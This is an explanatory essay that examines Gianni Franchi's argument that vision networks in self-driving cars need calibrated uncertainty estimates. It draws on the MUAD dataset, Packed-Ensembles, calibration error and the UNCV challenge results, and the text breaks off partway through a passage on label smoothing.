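# Gianni Franchi's case that vision AI must know when it does not know

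## What does Franchi argue, and what do his terms mean?

Gianni Franchi is a French computer-vision researcher who works on uncertainty quantification, which covers methods for estimating how far to trust a model's prediction. He earned his doctorate at Mines ParisTech in 2016 and, according to his CV, has taught at the engineering school ENSTA Paris since 2020. He is now a professor there and leads the Trustworthy AI group at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. According to his website, one aim there is to ensure that models "know when they don't know".

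Franchi's case concerns deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) that training sets from labelled examples. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A semantic segmentation network does this for every pixel, labelling one patch of a street scene as road and another as pedestrian. Self-driving cars use networks of this sort to perceive their surroundings. Franchi and his co-authors argue that such a network can be deployed safely only if, besides being accurate, it gives a reliable estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong.

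### The dog and the wild boar

Franchi makes his case most plainly in *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks*, an undated ENSTA Paris interview given shortly before a machine-learning conference in May 2023. He describes a network that has learned to recognise cats, dogs and birds, and is unbeatable at it. If someone shows it a car, which it has no label for, it will probably return "dog", because dogs vary in shape more than cats or birds do, and a car can pass for a new kind of dog with round legs. Franchi says the network will give this answer with 90% confidence.

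*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022), on which Franchi is the corresponding author, defines a network's confidence in its answer as the largest of the probabilities the network assigns to its labels. To get those probabilities, a standard classifier computes a raw score for each label, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the picture of the car produces a score of 4 for dog and 1 each for cat and bird. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so "dog" receives 54.6/60.0, or 91%. Scores of 1, −2 and −2 would also have produced 91%, since only the differences between the scores matter. The 91% compares dog with cat and bird, but does not measure whether the picture resembles any of them. A network with only these three labels cannot assign any probability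 to the picture showing something else.

Franchi's second example is a self-driving car that encounters a wild boar at a bend in a country lane. The car's network was trained on road signs, cars and common obstacles, but its training images contained no boars. He says there is a great risk that the network will interpret the animal as neither a tree nor a pedestrian, and will let the car continue towards an object that does not exist for the network.

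The two stories describe different problems. In the first, a wrong label comes with a high confidence score. In the second, Franchi mentions no score, and the problem is that the boar fits no category. Whether an uncertainty estimate could help with the boar depends on the type of network. A segmentation network has to label the boar's pixels as something, perhaps road, and low confidence on those pixels could serve as an alarm. An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds, may draw no box around the boar, so there would be no prediction to score.

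Neither story describes an experiment. Franchi names no network or dataset, and the 90% is best read as a typical figure. A year later, ENSTA Paris reprinted both examples in *Trustworthy AI made in ENSTA at CVPR 2024* (2024), adding in its own voice that such results "can be dangerous". The diagnosis is the same in both articles, but the most promising remedy changes from the ensemble, several networks whose answers one compares, to the Bayesian neural network, which uses probability distributions where an ordinary network has single fixed values.

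### The argument in steps

Put together from the interview, the papers and the teaching material, the argument runs as follows.

1. A car on the road will meet objects and conditions that were missing from its training data.
2. On such inputs a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.
3. The vehicle acts on the wrong answer.
4. A reliable estimate of uncertainty would allow the vehicle to act with caution instead.
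5. So safe deployment needs a reliable estimate of uncertainty.

Step 1 is the least controversial. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduce *MUAD* (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving), a dataset of synthetic street scenes, and explain why they made it. Public datasets usually under-represent bad weather. Pictures of rare situations are hard to find and slow to annotate, and the paper cites a figure of 3.3 hours for one image. Under those conditions, no collection effort will cover everything a road can contain.

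For step 2, Laurent and colleagues write that ordinary networks show "overconfidence in both correct and wrong predictions", and they cite three earlier papers. Two of these, by Nguyen and colleagues (2015) and Hein and colleagues (2019), concern inputs unlike the training data, as the step requires. The third, by Guo and colleagues (2017), mostly concerns familiar inputs. Its diagrams, which also appear in *Torch-Uncertainty Overview*, a July 2025 tutorial by Franchi, Lafage and colleagues, compare an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one. The deeper network is more accurate and much more overconfident on test pictures of the kind it was trained for. This is a reason for worry, but it doesn't show that the network would be overconfident about something unfamiliar, such as the boar.

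Franchi supports step 3 only with the boar story, in which the car drives on. He does not describe the planning software between the network's output and the brakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by another group, adds the missing contrast with a human driver, who notices being unsure of what lies ahead and will probably slow down. A network usually returns only its most likely answer, and the paper warns that this can lead to deaths.

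The 2025 tutorial supports step 4. Its closing slides state that knowing the level of uncertainty allows "more cautious decision-making", and an earlier slide states that decision-makers can adapt their actions to the model's level of confidence. The slides don't specify what caution would mean in a car, such as braking, slowing down or handing control to a person. *MUAD* comes closest, but it specifies only what the network should output, not what the car should do next. Franchi and colleagues kept nine classes of object, including bears, cows, deer and moose, out of the training images, and they expect a network to give these objects a low confidence score when they appear in the test images.

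The *MUAD* abstract states step 5 outright, but it does not follow from step 4 alone, because an estimate could help without being indispensable. The argument also needs the premise that engineers have no other adequate way of making the car cautious in the right places, such as a radar that detects an obstacle without identifying it. Franchi and his co-authors take this premise for granted.

### How strong is the claim?

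The wording of the claim varies between texts, as does the authorship. *MUAD*, written by eight authors from French universities, the car-parts maker Valeo's AI laboratory and a synthetic-data company, makes a strong version of it. Its abstract calls uncertainty estimation "essential for safe deployment" of networks in real-world autonomous systems, and its introduction repeats the point for driving. The abstract for Franchi's University of Trento seminar, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty*, has almost the same sentence without the word "safe".

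The introduction to *Packed-Ensembles* is more measured. Laurent and colleagues say that safety-critical systems such as autonomous driving must meet high requirements for accuracy, calibration (the agreement between confidence and actual accuracy), robustness to changes in the data, uncertainty estimation, and computational efficiency on limited hardware. They do not rank these five requirements. A perfectly calibrated network would still fall short if it ran too slowly for a moving car.

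The tutorials make milder claims still. Franchi and Laurent (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, give two reasons for quantifying uncertainty: wrong predictions in healthcare or autonomous systems can have severe consequences, and people who rely on a network need to know how confident its predictions are. The 2025 tutorial repeats both and adds that overconfident predictions may lead to unfair decisions and that uncertainty estimates make a system more accountable. Some of its added reasons have little to do with safety, such as using uncertainty to select the images most worth annotating. On safety, the slides describe knowledge of uncertainty as "contributing to" safer AI, a much weaker claim than calling it "essential".

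*MUAD* and *Packed-Ensembles* both come from 2022, so the dates do not suggest that Franchi changed his mind. The papers' purposes better explain the difference. *MUAD* offers a benchmark for uncertainty and calls uncertainty essential, while *Packed-Ensembles* offers an ensemble that needs less computation and lists computational efficiency among the requirements. Hardly anybody would dispute the weak claim that good uncertainty estimates help, so only the strong claim needs testing.

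### The workshop calls

The same ideas recur in the calls for papers of a workshop, Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV), which has run at the field's main conferences since 2022. Not all of these calls are Franchi's. The programme for the European Conference on Computer Vision, ECCV's *Workshops & Tutorials* (2022), names five organisers for the first workshop, led by Andrea Pilzer, and Franchi is not among them. They describe uncertainty quantification and calibration as tools that help engineers judge a model's reliability, which is "hugely beneficial to safe decision making", but they do not suggest that these tools are necessary.

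The slogan on Franchi's website already appears in the first call from the Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision Workshop (2022), which looks forward to methods "that know when they do not know". The call also says that most current models cannot reason about the confidence of their predictions, and that uncertainty quantification "will help recognize failure scenarios". Both statements appear in every later edition, so they are better treated as views shared by a research community than as Franchi's own doctrine. The UNCV Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2022) already listed safety-critical applications among its topics. It also advertised a $10,000 prize for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, funded by a regranting programme of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.

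Franchi joined the Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision Workshop for its second edition. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2023) lists him on a committee of eleven, and his CV says he was both chair and programme chair. That year the workshop ran a competition on the *MUAD* images, in which entrants had to produce confidence maps that would help a decision-maker find unfamiliar objects, some of them in rain, fog or snow. The text from the UNCV Workshop (2024) is close to that of 2022, and the conference's page, ECCV's *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision* (2024), names only Pilzer. That is not enough to attribute the 2024 call to Franchi.

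The workshop took up generative AI, meaning models that produce images or text, in 2025. Its organisers called for methods that take uncertainty into account, which they consider "more crucial than ever" now that generative AI has arrived (UNCV Workshop, 2025). The list of topics grew to include the reliability of models that combine vision and language, uncertainty in systems that can recognise objects outside a fixed list of labels, and uncertainty in generative models. CVPR's page for the workshop, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision*, lists Franchi as one of nine organisers. He was again one of nine for the fifth edition, scheduled for September 2026. In the call for that edition, *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification*, Pilzer (2026) goes further into generative AI, asking for work on hallucination (fluent output with false content), image and video generation,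 and abstention, where a model declines to answer.

The organisers do not say why generative AI should make the matter more crucial. For the car, steps 1 to 3 at least outline how a confident mistake leads to a collision. The calls contain no comparable account for an image generator or a model that describes photographs. One could surely be written, but the argument about driving does not apply to these systems as it stands.

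### What "reliable" means: calibration

Step 4 requires a reliable estimate, and "reliable" is usually defined in terms of calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so nobody can check whether "80%" was correct for a single picture of a dog.

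The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the 2025 tutorial, Franchi and colleagues sort N predictions into m bins by confidence, compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)|

where |Bᵢ| is the number of predictions in bin i and the sum runs over all m bins. A perfectly calibrated network scores 0. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6, and is right 60% of the time in each group. The gap is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so

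ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

In the first bin the network should have been right 45 times and was right 30 times.

According to the tutorial, the ECE depends on the choice of bins. For example, a network might make 50 predictions with 0.9 confidence and 50 with 0.5, and be right 70% of the time in both groups. With a separate bin for each group, both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. With one bin for all the predictions, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0, although the network has not changed.

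ECE does not measure whether a network is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the first example, the answers given at 0.9 confidence were no better than those given at 0.6. If the network had reported 0.6 every time, its ECE would have been 0, but its confidence would still have been useless for picking out the mistakes. A cautious car needs confidence that ranks predictions by reliability at least as much as it needs confidence that is right on average. The tutorial therefore pairs ECE with the sparsification error, which measures this ranking. It is calculated by discarding the least confident predictions first, tracking how the error on the remainder falls, and comparing that with the fall from discarding the worst mistakes first.

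### Two kinds of uncertainty, and distribution shift

The tutorial distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a network. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more data of the same kind will not remove it.

Two examples, which the slides credit to Gilles Louppe, illustrate the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In the first, a network trained on pictures of dogs has to classify a photograph of a cat. By the tutorial's definitions, this uncertainty is mainly epistemic, because the model lacks information that pictures of cats would provide. In the second, a network has to classify familiar animals (cats, dogs and cows), but some of the pictures are noisy because of the camera's limits. If noise has removed the features that distinguish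 a dog from a cow, additional pictures with the same noise will not restore them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Ensembles offer a way to tell the two apart numerically. Suppose two networks classify the same picture as either "dog" or "cat". If both give each label a probability of 50%, their averaged prediction is also 50% for each, and its entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the probability is spread, is 1 bit. If one network gives "dog" 100% and the other gives "cat" 100%, the average and its entropy are the same. The tutorial distinguishes these cases with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions. In the first case, each network's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0, which points to ambiguity in the picture. In the second, each has an entropy of 0, so the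 mutual information is 1 bit, which suggests that the training data did not settle which label is right.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The tutorial distinguishes a sensory shift, where the distribution of images P(x) changes, from a semantic shift, where the distribution of labels P(y) changes. Fog on a familiar street is a sensory shift. The boar is a semantic shift, as is any other out-of-distribution object, meaning an object of a kind absent from the training data. Both shifts can occur at once, as when a boar appears in fog.

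In *MUAD*, Franchi and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar weather produces aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects produce epistemic uncertainty. The half about weather is doubtful. Their training images show only normal weather, so part of a network's trouble with fog must come from never having seen any. Foggy training images would reduce that part, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition. Only the uncertainty about what the fog hides is aleatoric, and even that depends on the equipment. According to the 2025 tutorial, distribution shift can indeed count as either kind or both, and adding new features to the input, for example a second sensor, may make "irreducible" uncertainty reducible.

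The difficulty also affects measurement, because uncertainty has no ground truth. Datasets don't record how unsure a network should have been about a given pixel. According to the tutorial, epistemic uncertainty is hard to quantify, so researchers often test the narrower question of whether the network's confidence scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

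## What do the experiments by Franchi and his colleagues show?

MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset from 2022, tests the argument most directly, because its test images contain weather and objects that the training images lack. Franchi and colleagues rendered 10,413 street scenes with software that simulates light, weather and the camera's sensor. They used 3,420 for training and 492 for validation, all in normal weather, and 6,501 for testing. The seven test sets vary in whether they include medium or high-intensity fog, rain and snow, and whether they include nine classes of object absent from training, so researchers can measure the effects of bad weather and unfamiliar objects separately and together.

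### Calibration in severe weather

The segmentation experiments used two networks, DeepLab v3+ and the more recent SegFormer-B0. The score for accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of pixels where prediction and truth agree by the number that either of them assigns to the class, and then averages over the classes. Each network ran alone, as a deep ensemble, and with MC dropout, a cheaper method that switches off random units of one network, runs it several times on the same image and averages the results. Without unfamiliar objects, the results were these:

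| Network and method | mIoU, normal | ECE, normal | mIoU, severe weather | ECE, severe weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v3+, single | 68.90% | 0.0138 | 22.51% | 0.4567 |
| DeepLab v3+, MC dropout | 65.33% | 0.0172 | 27.68% | 0.3846 |
| DeepLab v3+, deep ensemble | 69.80% | 0.0129 | 23.91% | 0.4500 |
| SegFormer-B0, single | 69.04% | 0.0135 | 30.0% | 0.2396 |
| SegFormer-B0, MC dropout | 68.55% | 0.0119 | 26.59% | 0.1594 |
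| SegFormer-B0, deep ensemble | 70.00% | 0.0115 | 31.67% | 0.3167 |

The single DeepLab's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of about 1.4 percentage points in normal weather and about 46 points in severe weather. ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, but with segmentation this poor it is almost certainly too high. Low accuracy alone would not produce this gap, since a network that got a third of its pixels right and reported a confidence of one third would have an ECE of 0. DeepLab's confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy, which is good evidence for step 2 of Franchi's argument, at least for weather.

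The evidence for the remedy is much weaker. In severe weather, ensembling lowered DeepLab's ECE only slightly, from 0.4567 to 0.4500, and raised SegFormer's from 0.2396 to 0.3167. Replacing DeepLab with SegFormer helped far more than ensembling DeepLab did. Franchi and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles outperform the other strategies, though MC dropout seems better on the harder sets. For calibration, the advantage of deep ensembles holds in normal weather, where there was little error to correct. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so SegFormer's worse result with ensembling may be partly due to chance.

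The ensembles probably failed because all their members learned from the same clear-weather images. Averaging their predictions lowers confidence only where the members disagree, so it leaves confidence unchanged if fog leads every member to the same wrong label.

### Unfamiliar objects in bad weather

The benchmark uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a network's confidence picks out unfamiliar objects. The AUROC is the probability that the network is less confident about a random pixel from an unfamiliar object than about a random pixel from a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The single DeepLab scored 0.8624 in normal weather, 0.6349 in medium-intensity bad weather and 0.6023 in severe weather. Ensembling raised the severe-weather score only to 0.6101, and the SegFormer ensemble fell from 0.8843 in normal weather to 0.5939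 in severe weather.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the single DeepLab also wrongly flagged 39% of familiar ones in normal weather and 75% in severe weather. With that many false alarms, its flags would hardly distinguish a boar in heavy fog from the road around it.

Ensembles did better at estimating depth, which means predicting the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Franchi and colleagues modified a depth network to output a variance as well as a distance, and compared one such network with an ensemble of three. In severe weather the ensemble's distances were barely more accurate (a root-mean-square error of 7.50 against 7.68), but ranking its predictions by uncertainty came closer to ranking them by actual error (a sparsification error of 1.18 against 1.74). The ensemble's sparsification error was still about four times its value in normal weather.

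All these scenes are synthetic. The *MUAD* paper argues that methods rank similarly on real data, which gives some support to comparisons between methods but less to the scores themselves. A DeepLab model trained on MUAD reached an mIoU of only 16.71% on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs, compared with 76.84% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Matching the colours of the two datasets raised the first figure to 32.12%.

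### What the 2023 competitors did about it

The workshop's competition on MUAD images showed how much of the damage engineers could undo. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), whose last author is Franchi, describes 19 public entries. On a mixture of the test images, the organisers' baseline, a DeepLab v3+ with a larger backbone, had an AUROC of 0.7337 and an ECE of 0.2880. The runners-up had an AUROC of 0.9515 and an ECE of 0.0726. The winners had an AUROC of 0.9516 but no ECE, because their confidence scores no longer behaved like probabilities.

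Both teams switched to newer networks and added artificial rain and snow to the training images. The winners also simulated darkness, and the runners-up fog. Neither team's account separates the effect of these conditions from that of the newer networks. The winners also trained first on Cityscapes, which has labels for trains, motorcycles and bicycles. These are three of the nine classes that MUAD withholds as unfamiliar, so a third of those classes were not new to the winning networks.

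The teams knew that bad weather was coming and sensibly prepared for it. But Franchi's argument requires an uncertainty estimate that still works when nobody has prepared, and the competition's best results provide little evidence about that case.

The winners also observed that mIoU rose and AUROC fell as training went on, so they used heavily trained networks for the labels and more lightly trained ones for the confidence map. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which Franchi also co-wrote, describes a software library shaped by a similar concern. During training, the library saves a separate copy of the network for each measure of quality, because the version that segments best may not give the best uncertainty estimates.

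### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

In principle, an ensemble provides a confidence score and also reveals epistemic uncertainty through disagreement between its members. Mutual information measures this disagreement. It is zero when all the members assign the same probabilities and high when they assign high probabilities to different answers.

Suppose, though, that two networks both give 99% to "dog" and 1% to "cat", and the picture shows a car. The mutual information is zero and the total entropy is only 0.08 bits, so neither measure flags the error. Disagreement is a useful warning only if networks disagree about images they can't classify correctly, and MUAD's severe-weather results suggest that they often don't.

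The *MUAD* paper's supplement adds to the doubts about the paper's hypothesis that unfamiliar weather produces aleatoric uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues classify uncertainty from a shifted version of the training distribution as aleatoric, but then state that more training data can reduce it, which would usually make it epistemic. MUAD's weather sets therefore aren't a test of aleatoric uncertainty alone.

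Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) classify such images the opposite way. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, they used artificially corrupted photographs, some with fog or snow, to test *epistemic* estimates. For their main result, they applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78, so an image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

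Part of that correlation is real. Ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet, so a network also has fewer examples of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that an ordinary network's uncertainty correlated at only 0.15 with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. But they had tuned this measure on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became one level stronger.

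*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. Part of its evidence is that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do.

More recent work gives a less bleak picture, but one that depends more on definitions. In all the earlier tests, nobody knew the true uncertainty. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, from known functions with known noise. They could then calculate both kinds of uncertainty and compare the estimates from 17 methods with the true values. If epistemic uncertainty means the spread of functions that still fit the data, its true correlation with aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.42.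 The estimates from a neural-network ensemble correlated at 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true uncertainties. If epistemic uncertainty also includes the error of the network actually in use, the ensemble's estimates were somewhat too entangled. The second definition seems more relevant for a car, because the deployed network's mistakes are the ones that matter.

The same study casts doubt on the usual substitute test, which checks whether a method detects unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested whether they could detect reds. When the reds' measurements lay far from the whites', the methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates also detected reds best. When the researchers matched red and white wines for distance from the training data, ensembles detected reds best, with an AUROC of 0.666, and the two methods with the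 most accurate epistemic estimates fell almost to chance. A good AUROC on MUAD's unseen objects may therefore be useful without showing that a network's epistemic uncertainty is right. However, these experiments predicted numbers from tables of measurements, and results may differ for images.

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, studied a task closer to Franchi's, though with medical scans instead of street scenes. They trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three datasets that several doctors had annotated. Ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks performed well on every task. The other methods still showed some entanglement, because their success at detecting unfamiliar images depended on the choice of aleatoric method. That choice would not matter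 if the two estimates were separate.

Another approach is to separate the two estimates from the start. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains them through separate sets of weights, one to predict reducible error and the other to predict disagreement between human annotators. On five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the estimates without harming the predictions. However, the method requires labels that record where people disagree, which ordinary driving datasets seldom have.

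Franchi's central argument can hold even if the two kinds of uncertainty can't be cleanly separated. A car can slow down whenever its total uncertainty is high, without distinguishing between them. The distinction matters more to the engineers, who have to decide whether to collect more training images or add another sensor.

### Making ensembles affordable

A deep ensemble of four networks needs four times the memory and computation of one, which is a serious obstacle in a vehicle. Packed-Ensembles, the method that Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2022, fits several small networks inside a single one. It works like this:

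1. Choose the number of subnetworks, say four. Dividing each layer's channels (its parallel streams of features) equally among them would leave each subnetwork a quarter as wide as the original.
2. Widen the subnetworks again to recover some capacity. With a factor of two, each is half as wide as the original. A layer's parameter count depends on its input channels multiplied by its output channels, so each subnetwork has about a quarter of the original's parameters, and all four together have about as many as one ordinary network.
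3. Keep the subnetworks apart with grouped convolutions, in which each filter reads only the channels of its own group. This amounts to setting every connection between subnetworks to zero. A further division within each subnetwork saves more parameters.
4. Send the image through all four in one pass, and average the four sets of probabilities.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the expected calibration error was 0.031 for a single network and 0.008 for both the packed and the deep ensemble. The single network was 95.1% accurate, the packed ensemble 95.9% and the deep ensemble 96.0%. The packed ensemble had 14.55 million parameters, compared with 94.08 million for the deep ensemble and 23.52 million for the single network, and it needed about a fifth of the deep ensemble's arithmetic. With the smaller ResNet-18, Packed-Ensembles matched the deep ensemble less closely,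 reaching 94.3% accuracy against 95.1% and raising more false alarms when detecting unfamiliar images.

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures of everyday things such as cats, ships and lorries, not road scenes, and the ECE figures come from test pictures like those used in training. They show that an ensemble's benefits can be achieved with much less computing than people had assumed. But a lighter imitation of a deep ensemble would presumably share the overconfidence in fog that the MUAD tests found.

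Starting from an already trained network also saves computation. In *Make Me a BNN* (2023, presented at CVPR in 2024), Franchi, Laurent and colleagues add random noise to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, and briefly retrain only those layers. Repeating this three or four times and averaging predictions over many draws of the noise approximates a Bayesian neural network.

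### Large pre-trained networks and the BRAVO challenge

The MUAD and CIFAR-10 figures are now of historical interest, because the networks behind them are small and had little or no broad pre-training. The BRAVO challenge, held at the 2024 edition of the same workshop, shows what has changed. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions. Franchi is not an author, but Andrei Bursuc, who worked with him on MUAD and Packed-Ensembles, is. In the main track, entrants trained their models on Cityscapes alone, and the models then had to handle real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, real unfamiliar objects, and several kinds of artificial disturbance.

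Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe a simple winning entry in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They took DINOv2, a network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled images, added a single layer to turn those features into labels, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. Its ECE, averaged over the test sets with known objects, was 0.020, against 0.307 for a large SegFormer baseline. The entry's AUROC for unfamiliar objects was 0.977. Its confidence score was just the largest probability from one network, the same score that misleads in Franchi's story of the car and the dog.

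Vu and colleagues take the results as evidence that large-scale pre-training is important. The evidence is good for detecting unfamiliar objects. With networks of the same size, DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 0.949, and a network pre-trained only on the much smaller ImageNet-1K reached 0.865. The evidence is weaker for calibration, because the ImageNet network's ECE of 0.017 was slightly better than that of every DINOv2 entry except one, which equalled it. The ImageNet network had this low ECE despite a poor mIoU of 44.9%. Something other than the scale of pre-training must explain it, and Kerssies and colleagues say they do not know what.

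BRAVO also shows that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. When Kerssies and colleagues replaced the single output layer on their largest DINOv2 network with a more elaborate one, they got the most accurate segmentation in their comparison and the best detection of unfamiliar objects, but noticeably less reliable confidence estimates on ordinary pixels. One rival ensemble had a very poor ECE of 0.527 but was slightly better than the winning entry at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training on more driving datasets, which a second track allowed, did not improve the results.

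Ensembles may be worse at estimating epistemic uncertainty when their networks are larger. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier findings of "epistemic collapse", in which the members of an ensemble agree more as the networks grow, until the epistemic estimate almost vanishes. If this also happens with road scenes, mutual information will be least informative in the large networks that now segment best.

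## Is calibrated uncertainty necessary for safe deployment, and is it enough?

Franchi and his co-authors assume that only an uncertainty estimate can make a car cautious when it should be. The best argument for this assumption comes from decision theory. A car choosing between braking and driving on must account for both how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is, so it needs a probability from somewhere.

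### When a tiny error in a probability matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that braking carries a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a loss of 1,000. If the probability of a pedestrian ahead is p, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds 0.001. In one kind of scene the true probability is 0.005, but the network's estimate is 0.0005, so the car drives on. Over 10,000 such scenes it hits 50 pedestrians, for a total loss of 50,000. Braking every time would have led to a total loss of 10,000, assuming that it always prevents the collision.

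This error barely changes the ECE. The network's confidence in "no pedestrian" is 99.95% and it is right 99.5% of the time, a gap of 0.0045. If every scene were like this, the ECE would be 0.0045, which is lower than any of the normal-weather scores on MUAD. If 1% of scenes were, they would add 0.000045. The example supports Franchi's case that good probabilities are needed, but it also shows that a low ECE is weak evidence that a network has them.

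Engineers can compensate for a miscalibrated network by adjusting the braking threshold, but this amounts to calibrating the network at one point, and a car needs more than one. If the network always reported a tenth of the true rate, engineers could lower the threshold to 0.0001 and the car would brake exactly when it should. That threshold would be wrong with a lorry close behind, when braking might do 20 units of harm and the car should brake only above a true probability of 0.02. The relation between reported and true rates can also change with the weather. DeepLab's calibration error on MUAD was about 33 times higher in severe weather than in normal weather, so a threshold tuned in normal weather may be useless in fog.

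The strong claim is therefore most plausible, but also hardest to verify, for a car that faces many kinds of decision in changing conditions. To be 95% sure that a rate is below 0.001, engineers need about 3,000 independent scenes with no pedestrian, for each kind of scene and each kind of weather. The argument also does not require the probability to come from the network that interprets the camera images. A radar or a laser scanner could supply part of it.

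### What a perfectly calibrated network can miss

A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. The same problem can arise in the braking example. Suppose the network assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.0005 to each of 10,000 scenes. The 9,000 daylight scenes contain no pedestrians, and five of the 1,000 dusk scenes contain one. The network is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, because five in 10,000 is 0.0005. At dusk, though, the true rate is 0.005, and the car should brake every time.

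A model can also rank its answers well without being calibrated. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, which Franchi co-wrote, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out that raising every answer's true probability of being correct to the power of 1,000 would not change the order. An answer with a 99.9% chance of being right would then score 0.37, and one with a 99% chance would score 0.00004. These scores are far too low as probabilities, but discarding the lowest first would still remove the answers most likely to be wrong.

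A network can have an ECE of 0 on test images that contain only known classes and still label Franchi's wild boar "road" with 99% confidence. Adding boars to the test set would barely raise the ECE. If they filled 0.01% of the pixels, and the network were 99% confident and wrong on all of them, they would add at most about 0.0001. Detecting unknown objects requires a score that separates them from known ones, but Xia and colleagues found that scores designed for this do poorly at flagging ordinary mistakes. A car may well need one score for objects it has no label for and another for known objects it has mislabeled.

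### Label smoothing

Most of Xia and colleagues' paper is about label smoothing, a training technique that makes networks less confident and their warnings worse. An ordinary training label gives the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of that probability and spreads it equally over all classes. With 1,000 classes and an α of 0.1, the right class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. Engineers use it widely because it tends to improve accuracy, and earlier studies found that it can also improve calibration.

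The researchers tested its effect on selective classification, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a DeepLab v3+ segmentation network on Cityscapes, from scratch each time, varying only α. For each threshold they recorded coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers.

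Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models answered nearly everything, but it increased them when the models answered selectively. With a 1% error limit on ImageNet, every smoothed model had to decline almost all images. In one Cityscapes scene, the ordinary and the smoothed network both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. The researchers mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object, although the networks had trained only on photographs. They then let each network answer only the tenth of the images on which it was most confident. For ResNet-50, the errors were:

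| Smoothing strength α | Wrong answers on photographs | Wrong answers on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 | 549 of 2,280 |
| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 |

The smoothed networks answered more of the sketches and got a larger share of them wrong, 27.4% at the highest strength compared with 6.4% without smoothing. A second classifier, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern less strongly.

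This is surprising, because smoothing lowers the target for every image by the same rule and leaves the order of the targets unchanged. Xia and colleagues explain it through the adjustments that training makes to a network's raw scores. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the winning score of

α × (1 − P(error) − 1/K),

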